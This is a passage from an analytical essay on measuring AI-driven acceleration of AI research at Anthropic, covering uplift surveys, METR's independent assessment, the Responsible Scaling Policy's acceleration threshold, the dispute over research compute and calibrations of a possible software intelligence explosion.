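The relevant elasticity for the feedback loop is that of research effort with respect to AI capability. Nothing in the table measures research effort, and more code does not necessarily mean more research. For example, people at a laboratory might write 100 lines of code a day while AI agents add 900 more for charts and dashboards. AI would then write 90 per cent of the code, and total code output would be ten times higher, but the research may have hardly changed.

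Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. One reader replied that the quality of merged code would then have to have fallen a long way, but low value doesn't necessarily mean low quality, since good code can still do something that hardly matters. Many Anthropic staff consider Claude's code about as good as their own.

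AI also speeds up a whole job by less than it speeds up a single task if it doesn't help with the rest of the work. A researcher who codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and codes four times as fast with AI, finishes the same work in 25 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast overall. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate the time saved in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff, and got factors of about 1.5 to 13. The sessions cover only work that people chose to give to AI, and METR treats the result as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

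People also take on extra work because AI makes it quick. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, yet the website may be worth very little. Anthropic gives an example of more useful extra work. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which cut those errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic would presumably never have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

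The 26 per cent figure has the same problem. Suppose Anthropic's staff led 100 units of work in February and still lead 100 in August, while Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 26 per cent. Total research has risen by 35 per cent if Claude's units are worth as much as the staff's, but by only 3.5 per cent if they are worth a tenth as much.

Uplift compares productivity with AI to productivity without it, but the feedback loop depends on how much one better model adds, so even a perfect measure of uplift would not be enough. If staff are 3.5 times as productive with the old model as without AI, and 4 times as productive with the new one, the new model adds 14 per cent. In METR's survey, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is a gain of 54 per cent over a year of better models, better tools and more practice. Respondents' forecast of 2.5 for 2027 implies a gain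 of 25 per cent over the following year, so they expected gains to slow.

### From eight times the code to one researcher's output

In a note that some METR colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa (2026) tries to estimate how much an increase in code raises research output. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is the geometric mean of coding and other work, so eight times as much code multiplies output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83.

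The general version allows for any elasticity of substitution σ, here between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. If AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive, the uplift $U$ and the rise in code $M$ are

$$U = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}g^{\sigma-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Kwa had the eightfold figure. The last two columns apply the same formulas to the 45-fold figure for the third quarter.

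| σ | Coding speed-up implied by 8 times the code | Researcher uplift | Coding speed-up implied by 45 times the code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.75 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 23 | 12 |

At eight times the code, σ makes almost no difference to the estimate. If σ is low, researchers move their time from coding to other work, so coding must have become much faster for code to rise eightfold. If σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. These two effects cancel out when code rises about 7.4-fold. At 45-fold, the estimate ranges from 3.7 if σ is low to 12 if it is high. The low-σ case requires a 550-fold speed-up in coding, which nobody is likely to believe, but it would be just as wrong to be certain of the 12. More probably, much of the new code is not comparable with the old, or Anthropic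 counted it differently.

Kwa adjusts the eightfold figure in several ways. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' code was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code and an uplift of about two. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5 rather than eight. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5, excluding any help with work other than coding.

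Nate Rush, a METR colleague, thinks this puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. The method also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that some may write more code because coding has become fun.

### From one researcher's output to AI progress

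Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, asks what would follow if the fourfold figure were true. It defines uplift strictly. A fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present AI and having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. That is worth more than having four times as many staff, and far more than a fourfold time saving on this week's tasks, some of which people took on only because AI made them quick.

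Research speeds up by less than staff do, because the number of chips available for experiments stays the same. Greenblatt assumes that the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55 and experimental compute raised to the power 0.45, so a fourfold uplift in labour alone makes this research 2.1 times as fast. In this model, algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and growth in training compute for the rest. Overall progress is then about $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.1 + \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 1.75 times as fast.

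Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning in the system card and reached a much lower figure, putting overall progress at less than twice its normal speed. It said that doubling the speed of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of about fivefold would be enough. Different values for the exponent on labour could explain most of that gap.

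| Exponent on labour | Overall progress with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | 39-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7-fold |

Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The spending data discussed earlier suggested 0.25 to 0.4, so Anthropic's position is defensible, although the company has not published its calculation. Greenblatt suspects the poll may not measure uplift in the strict sense.

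Greenblatt does not believe the fourfold figure, and guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55. In the same model, an uplift of 1.55 would speed up AI progress by 18 per cent, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would speed it up by 44 per cent. Anthropic's own follow-up supports some scepticism. When it checked early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind.

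Anthropic still did not believe in August 2026 that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In an outside assessment that November, METR put the company's pace at about twice that of a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but this figure compares the pace with the previous year's, not with what it would have been without AI.

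### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

Anthropic used a 16-person survey on Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the model could not automate AI research. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises this option as far too coarse, since someone who saw a 40 per cent chance had to give the same answer as someone who saw none.

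Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In the questionnaire, Anthropic also told staff what the results were for and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have led them to understate what the model could do.

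METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but relied on other evidence, including months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a field of research. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it.

That survey asked whether AI could replace people, so not every objection to it applies to the fourfold poll. The doubt about whether staff can judge AI's effects still applies, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In METR's own survey, seven people gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

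### Why the trend may still be informative

If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out of any comparison over time. For example, if staff report an uplift of 2 and later 4 when the true values are 1.25 and 2.5, they overstate both levels but correctly report that uplift doubled.

Two of Anthropic's internal tests also show rising performance, and neither relies on people's impressions of their own productivity. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so the comparison between models matters more.

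The other test uses 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred the next step suggested by Mythos Preview to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

The exaggeration may itself be growing, which would weaken the argument. Kwa expects people to use coding time more wastefully as uplift increases, and the jump from 8 to 45 times the code in one quarter looks more like a change in what people produce than a fivefold increase in research. Respondents gave METR's figure for March 2025 from memory a year later, when they knew how much better the tools had become. The direction of the trend is therefore much better established than its speed.

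The estimated strength of the feedback loop depends on the size of the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues use reported engineer uplift to roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that the effect is growing. At that rate, productivity rises about fourfold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A 1.55-fold rise over the same 16 points would mean a gain of less than 3 per cent per point.

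## An outside assessment inside Anthropic, and the dispute over its cause

Surveys and code counts show only what a company chooses to release about itself. Anthropic gave METR a much closer look from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

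METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute. Outsiders can examine the benchmark result fairly well but have to take much of the explanation for it on trust.

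### Twice the old pace

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR could also apply to unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

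The confidence interval covers only the statistical error under one analysis of the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for this last result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise only corrects an error. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

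The shape of the curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that the internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped only once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, which is a possible reading of the public models alone. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from moving to a larger model would not repeat every year. dprkay also suspects that some of the internal models are early versions of public ones, which would mean the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

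### What else could have caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own figures, including training compute for each area of training. Public figures support this conclusion. Suppose a point on Anthropic's index means the same as a point on Epoch AI's, where multiplying effective compute by $e$ (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. Then a gain of 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, and a gain of 29 points requires about 87-fold growth. If algorithmic efficiency had continued to triple each year, training compute would have had to grow 29-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Anthropic's total compute bill for research and customers was only about six times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2025, at annual rates.

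So most of the acceleration must have come from better algorithms, data and training methods. METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, is due to AI, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

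METR thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic staff mention some too. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment brought up hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives the most specific rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In the second half of that year, when reasoning models appeared, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist attributes OpenAI's speed-up to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model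 practises problems and gets rewarded for good answers, and asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not good enough in 2024.

Epoch AI has tested the public data for such a break. Across three of its four measures of capability, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that several things changed in the same few months, including the amount of inference compute and the use of reinforcement learning, so even this well-studied break has no single established cause.

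The 2024 break shows that a new training method can double the pace of progress for a long time with little help from AI in the research. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that isn't enough to show that agents caused it, since OpenAI's lasted too. nostalgebraist's pattern poses another problem for METR's account. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, so if agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI should have had a second one. A fairly good answer is that agent use at OpenAI took off only in the summer of 2026, so any effect on released models might not be visible yet.

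Both explanations could be partly right. Reinforcement learning might have started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI help might have become the main cause as the models improved. That would fit both METR's distinction between late 2025 and now and dprkay's guess that the speed-up was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently.

Data that combine several companies can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic made up more of the total. The industry's best benchmark score can mislead in a similar way, because it follows whichever company is ahead.

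### Who gets the credit for extra experiments

Ruling out training compute does not rule out the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Denain and Wu found that at the companies with published figures, final training runs take only a minority of research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a reply to METR from 28 November, starts from this other compute. It argues that if AI lets researchers produce and code more ideas, a laboratory has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them.

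Tadepalli uses the model from Redwood Research described earlier. With $N$ for research labour (human and AI) and $E$ for research compute,

$$\text{speed of software progress} \propto N^{0.55}E^{0.45}.$$

If research compute stays on its old trend, doubling the speed requires a labour uplift of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. Extra compute quickly reduces the required uplift.

| Research compute, relative to its old trend | Labour uplift needed to double the speed | Labour's share of the acceleration (log scale) |
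|---|---|---|
| On trend | 3.5 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 2.5 | 74% |
| 2 times | 2.0 | 55% |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 29% |
| 4.7 times | 1.0 | 0% |

Research compute has to be compared with its trend because the old pace already relied on compute growing every year. Under Kwa's central estimate, an uplift of 2.5 for researchers in the spring of 2026, the speed would double if research compute were 50 per cent above trend.

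A sensible laboratory should keep buying compute until one more chip is worth no more than it costs. In this model, the benefit of an extra unit of compute is proportional to $(N/E)^{0.55}$. If the price of compute and the value of faster progress stay the same, so does the best ratio of labour to compute. A laboratory whose researchers become three times as productive should therefore triple its research compute. This holds in any model where doubling both inputs doubles the speed, which helps to explain why Tadepalli can say the result does not depend on the exact equation.

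Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the joint effect and compute for 45 per cent. Splitting the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI in the same ratio gives 44 per cent to AI and 36 per cent to research compute, with 20 per cent left for other causes. The spending shares discussed earlier suggested a lower exponent on labour, between 0.25 and 0.4, which would reduce AI's share to between 20 and 32 per cent.

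The weak point is the assumption of a constant price. Anthropic has been paying far more for compute at short notice than under its long contracts, so each extra chip probably cost more than the last, which would have led it to buy fewer. If the marginal cost rises by half with every doubling of research compute, labour accounts for 72 per cent of the joint effect; if the marginal cost doubles, labour accounts for 77 per cent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, estimates that the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling for AI to reach 80 per cent. That is a steep rise, but not impossible in a year when every large developer wanted more chips.

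Tadepalli is also inferring what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. The public accounts provide only a weak check on this inference. Anthropic's compute bill rose sixfold, whereas growth at the 3.7-fold annual rate estimated for the field would have raised it about 4.4-fold over the same period. That would put compute about a third above trend, but the bill includes the cost of serving customers and reflects higher prices. METR did see internal data and may have had good reasons to think that research compute mattered less.

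METR may also have credited AI with the extra experiments, because Anthropic would not have found them worth running without AI to devise and code them. This is a reasonable way to measure AI's total effect, since without AI tools Anthropic would lose both their direct help and much of its reason for the additional chips. But if a government capped research compute, Anthropic would lose the extra experiments and keep the tools. Tadepalli is considering this second case, and concludes that the evidence favours regulating research compute.

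Only the direct help counts towards a software intelligence explosion. The extra chips can count towards the wider loop, which runs through revenue, but only to the extent that revenue from better models paid for them.

The answer also affects estimates of how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra reasons that if the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute grows at its old rate, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, that requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Ideas also get used up faster at the new pace, so Cotra's rough guess for today is 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report. But this calculation assumes that research compute has not grown faster than before. If it is now twice what the old trend would have produced, the range falls to between 2 and 4.5.

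### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold. First, the company must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Second, the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

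The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this, partly because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

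In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also thought it plausible that the early warning threshold had already been crossed by then. Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

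Some of this disagreement arises because, as noted earlier, METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compares it with the pace it would have without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's central estimates and still truthfully say that AI has not doubled its speed.

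The policy refers to the historical rate, though, which favours Cotra. It requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's comparison period also includes most of 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, so the ratio to a period without such help could be higher than 1.9. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may be above the average for the period METR used. It also excludes faster growth in compute, so the threshold is harder to meet if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

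The benchmark is imprecise however the rules are read. A value of 2 lies well inside METR's confidence interval, but 1.4 is also a defensible estimate. The case that Anthropic should treat the threshold as met is stronger than the case that it has actually met it, because an early warning is meant to come before anyone is certain.

### Progress on messier work

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Ramez Naam doubts that gains on such tasks carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon forecasts with figures released by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolated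 horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

A large gap in levels does not necessarily mean slow progress. Some requests in real work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests are like this, a model must succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its measured horizon could then be very short even if it handles most long tasks well.

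The growth figures are harder to dismiss. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If models are improving quickly on benchmarks but slowly at the work of AI researchers, each benchmark point adds less to research effort, and the feedback loop is weaker than benchmark trends suggest. But four months at one company is a short record, and impossible requests would also slow growth in the measured horizon as models approached the limit of what can be done.

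Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be further ahead than its competitors. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR's result and Naam's can both be correct, since METR's concerns tasks with clear answers at Anthropic and Naam's concerns everyday work at its competitors.

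### Why a faster pace might not sustain itself

Even if METR is right about everything, including the 80 per cent, Anthropic's progress might still slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips, because it needed growing inputs to maintain its old pace.

In an invented example, a laboratory's pace of progress doubles in one year while algorithmic efficiency doubles twice. Staff and chips grow at their usual rate, which used to be just enough to keep the pace steady, so better AI causes the entire acceleration. The example assumes that research effort translates fully into progress (λ = 1). The first four rows of the table count doublings of research effort over the year.

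| | Each doubling of efficiency makes the next twice as hard (β = 1) | Each makes the next 1.4 times as hard (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to offset rising difficulty | 2 | 1 |
| Needed to double the pace | 1 | 1 |
| Supplied by the usual growth in staff and chips | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Supplied by better AI | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| With staff and chips fixed, each further doubling of efficiency takes | 15% longer than the last | 10% less time than the last |

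An outside evaluator would see the same doubled pace in both cases and correctly attribute all of it to AI, but the loop sustains itself only in the case where β is 0.5. When β is one, AI supplies 1.6 doublings of effort while rising difficulty requires two, and ordinary hiring and chip purchases make up the difference. The evaluator would need to know β to tell which case applies to Anthropic, and could hardly estimate it from eleven weeks of access to one company's recent data.

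The shape of the trend does not help much either. METR's main fit has a steeper straight line after October 2025, which means progress at a faster but constant rate. A self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep getting steeper. A year of data since the break is too little, and the errors on individual scores are too large, to tell a slowly steepening curve from a straight line.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. This is a significant finding about Anthropic as it operates. But according to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli thinks METR's view of experimental compute holds because Anthropic can buy more of it. With a fixed stock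 of chips, the same laboratory might already have run into a compute bottleneck.

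## Putting the estimates together: published calibrations and forecasts

No laboratory has tried to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, so economists have to calculate whether one could. They multiply three numbers: the return to research (r), how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues have estimates of the first and third numbers but almost no evidence on the second, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed one.

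### The 15 per cent threshold

They set r to one because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so, by their estimate, have laboratory staff and compute for experiments. For the third number they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of compute. The condition is then

$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > 0.154.$$

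One more point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 17 per cent (0.154 log points). Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, had made its research about 17 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 and assume there was no uplift in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so each point raised the uplift by about 9 per cent (ln(4)/16). They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, in which case the loop is even further from sustaining itself.

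The conclusion depends on r, and therefore on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues published the 3-fold row of this table, with the fourfold uplift. The other results come from applying their formula to the low and high estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Threshold per index point | With a fourfold uplift (9% per point) | With a twofold uplift (4% per point) |
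|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | Below | Below |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | Below | Below |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Above | Below |

The loop sustains itself only if efficiency improves tenfold a year and the staff's fourfold figure is right. Someone who accepts both Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress and the Anthropic survey would therefore use the same formula as Cunningham and colleagues but reach the opposite conclusion.

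### Inputs that may not fit together

The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the slope of 6.5. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 45-fold, and the index should rise by about 25 points a year. Anthropic's models gained only about 15 points a year before October 2025. A slope of 3.9 would fit both the tenfold figure and the 15-point gain, but it would raise the threshold from 7 to 12 per cent, and the fourfold uplift would no longer be enough. The same correction lowers the threshold for 1.5-fold progress from 42 to 34 per cent. The true slope could well be below 6.5, because larger models have usually come out later and used better algorithms, so some of the gain attributed to compute in a comparison across models may be due to algorithms.

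The growth rates also come from different periods. The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress uses models released up to 2023, when AI did little of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues can reasonably leave AI labour out of research effort. The tenfold estimate includes more recent gains, some of which AI may have helped to produce. If inference for research makes up 5 per cent of research spending and grows 100-fold a year, research effort grows 3.6-fold a year instead of threefold, r falls from 2.1 to 1.8, and the threshold becomes 8.5 per cent. The fourfold uplift, at 8.7 per cent per point before rounding, would then be almost exactly on the threshold.

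The 9 per cent estimate also has problems. Researchers used far more inference in 2026 than in early 2025, so part of their uplift came from more AI labour rather than better models. The calculation also treats staff productivity as research effort, although staff are only one input. The spending data and the Redwood Research model suggest an exponent on labour between 0.25 and 0.55, which means a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only 2 to 5 per cent per point.

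An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the effect of each point. If the uplift went from two to four over the last four points, each of those points added 17 per cent to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project similarly argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that each index point must recently have multiplied uplift by a larger factor than before.

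### Turning time horizons into automated tasks

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it is now. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually produce a software intelligence explosion if they continued with chips and staff fixed. As derived earlier, such an explosion requires the cost of AI labour to fall fast enough (the efficiency condition) and the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough (the capability condition). For each condition, the relevant return has to exceed one.

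The efficiency return is simpler to estimate. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by that of laboratory staff (0.86) and gets 1.07.

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon as a substitute. The method assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length, measured in skilled human working time, and none longer. The human share of research is then the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the model's horizon.

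To estimate that share, Tadepalli looks at how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than $h$ falls roughly as a power of $h$:

$$1-\alpha \propto h^{-k}, \qquad k = 1.31.$$

Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still do 10 per cent of the work, they will do about 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two.

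Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software, since the rest came from extra training compute and would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The capability return is

$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R},$$

where $s$ is the software share, $g_h$ is the growth rate of the horizon and $g_R$ is that of research staff. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, this gives 3.45. Each doubling of research effort would then raise the limit that human tasks place on research about 11-fold. A twofold rise would be enough, so efficiency looks like the more likely obstacle.

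### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the chance of an explosion. The ranges span the published evidence but do not show how likely each value is. Every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 counts as equally likely, because nobody has estimated how easily AI labour can replace human researchers. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so an explosion that occurs in a simulated draw might fail in reality for lack of chips.

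The efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent of draws, but small changes to the method would change that figure considerably. If Tadepalli had used only the estimate based on inference prices, instead of averaging it with three estimates from training, the efficiency return would be 1.36 and the condition would hold in roughly three quarters of draws. If research effort included compute for experiments, the return would be 0.80 and the condition would hold in under a third of draws.

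The capability estimate is less robust than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. The best models already have horizons about as long as the longest task, so the rule that each doubling automates 60 per cent of what remains is an extrapolation beyond this point. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives $k$ = 0.52, which means each doubling automates only 30 per cent of what remains. Either this change or setting σ to zero reduces the capability return to 1.4, and both together reduce it to about 0.5.

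Task length may also be the wrong measure of what people will still have to do. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed days of engineering but dropped good hypotheses after weak tests. A person might decide whether to drop a hypothesis in ten minutes, so under Tadepalli's method that decision would count as having been automated long ago. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and include few such decisions.

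Both calibrations put the return to research close to one, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ in how much research effort rises when efficiency improves by 1 per cent. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually does almost all the work, so effort rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in AI labour. The figures used by Cunningham and colleagues imply a rise of about 0.6 per cent (0.087 × 6.5), because people still do much of the research. A loop could therefore fail their test today but pass Tadepalli's once AI does almost all the work.

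### How fast and how far an explosion could go

Even if the threshold is passed, how much would change, and how soon, remains largely uncertain. Tom Davidson built an early formal model of this question in 2023, in which growth in effective compute lets AI take over more and more tasks, including research tasks. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 simulations start later, once AI has fully automated AI research, and follow software progress from there.

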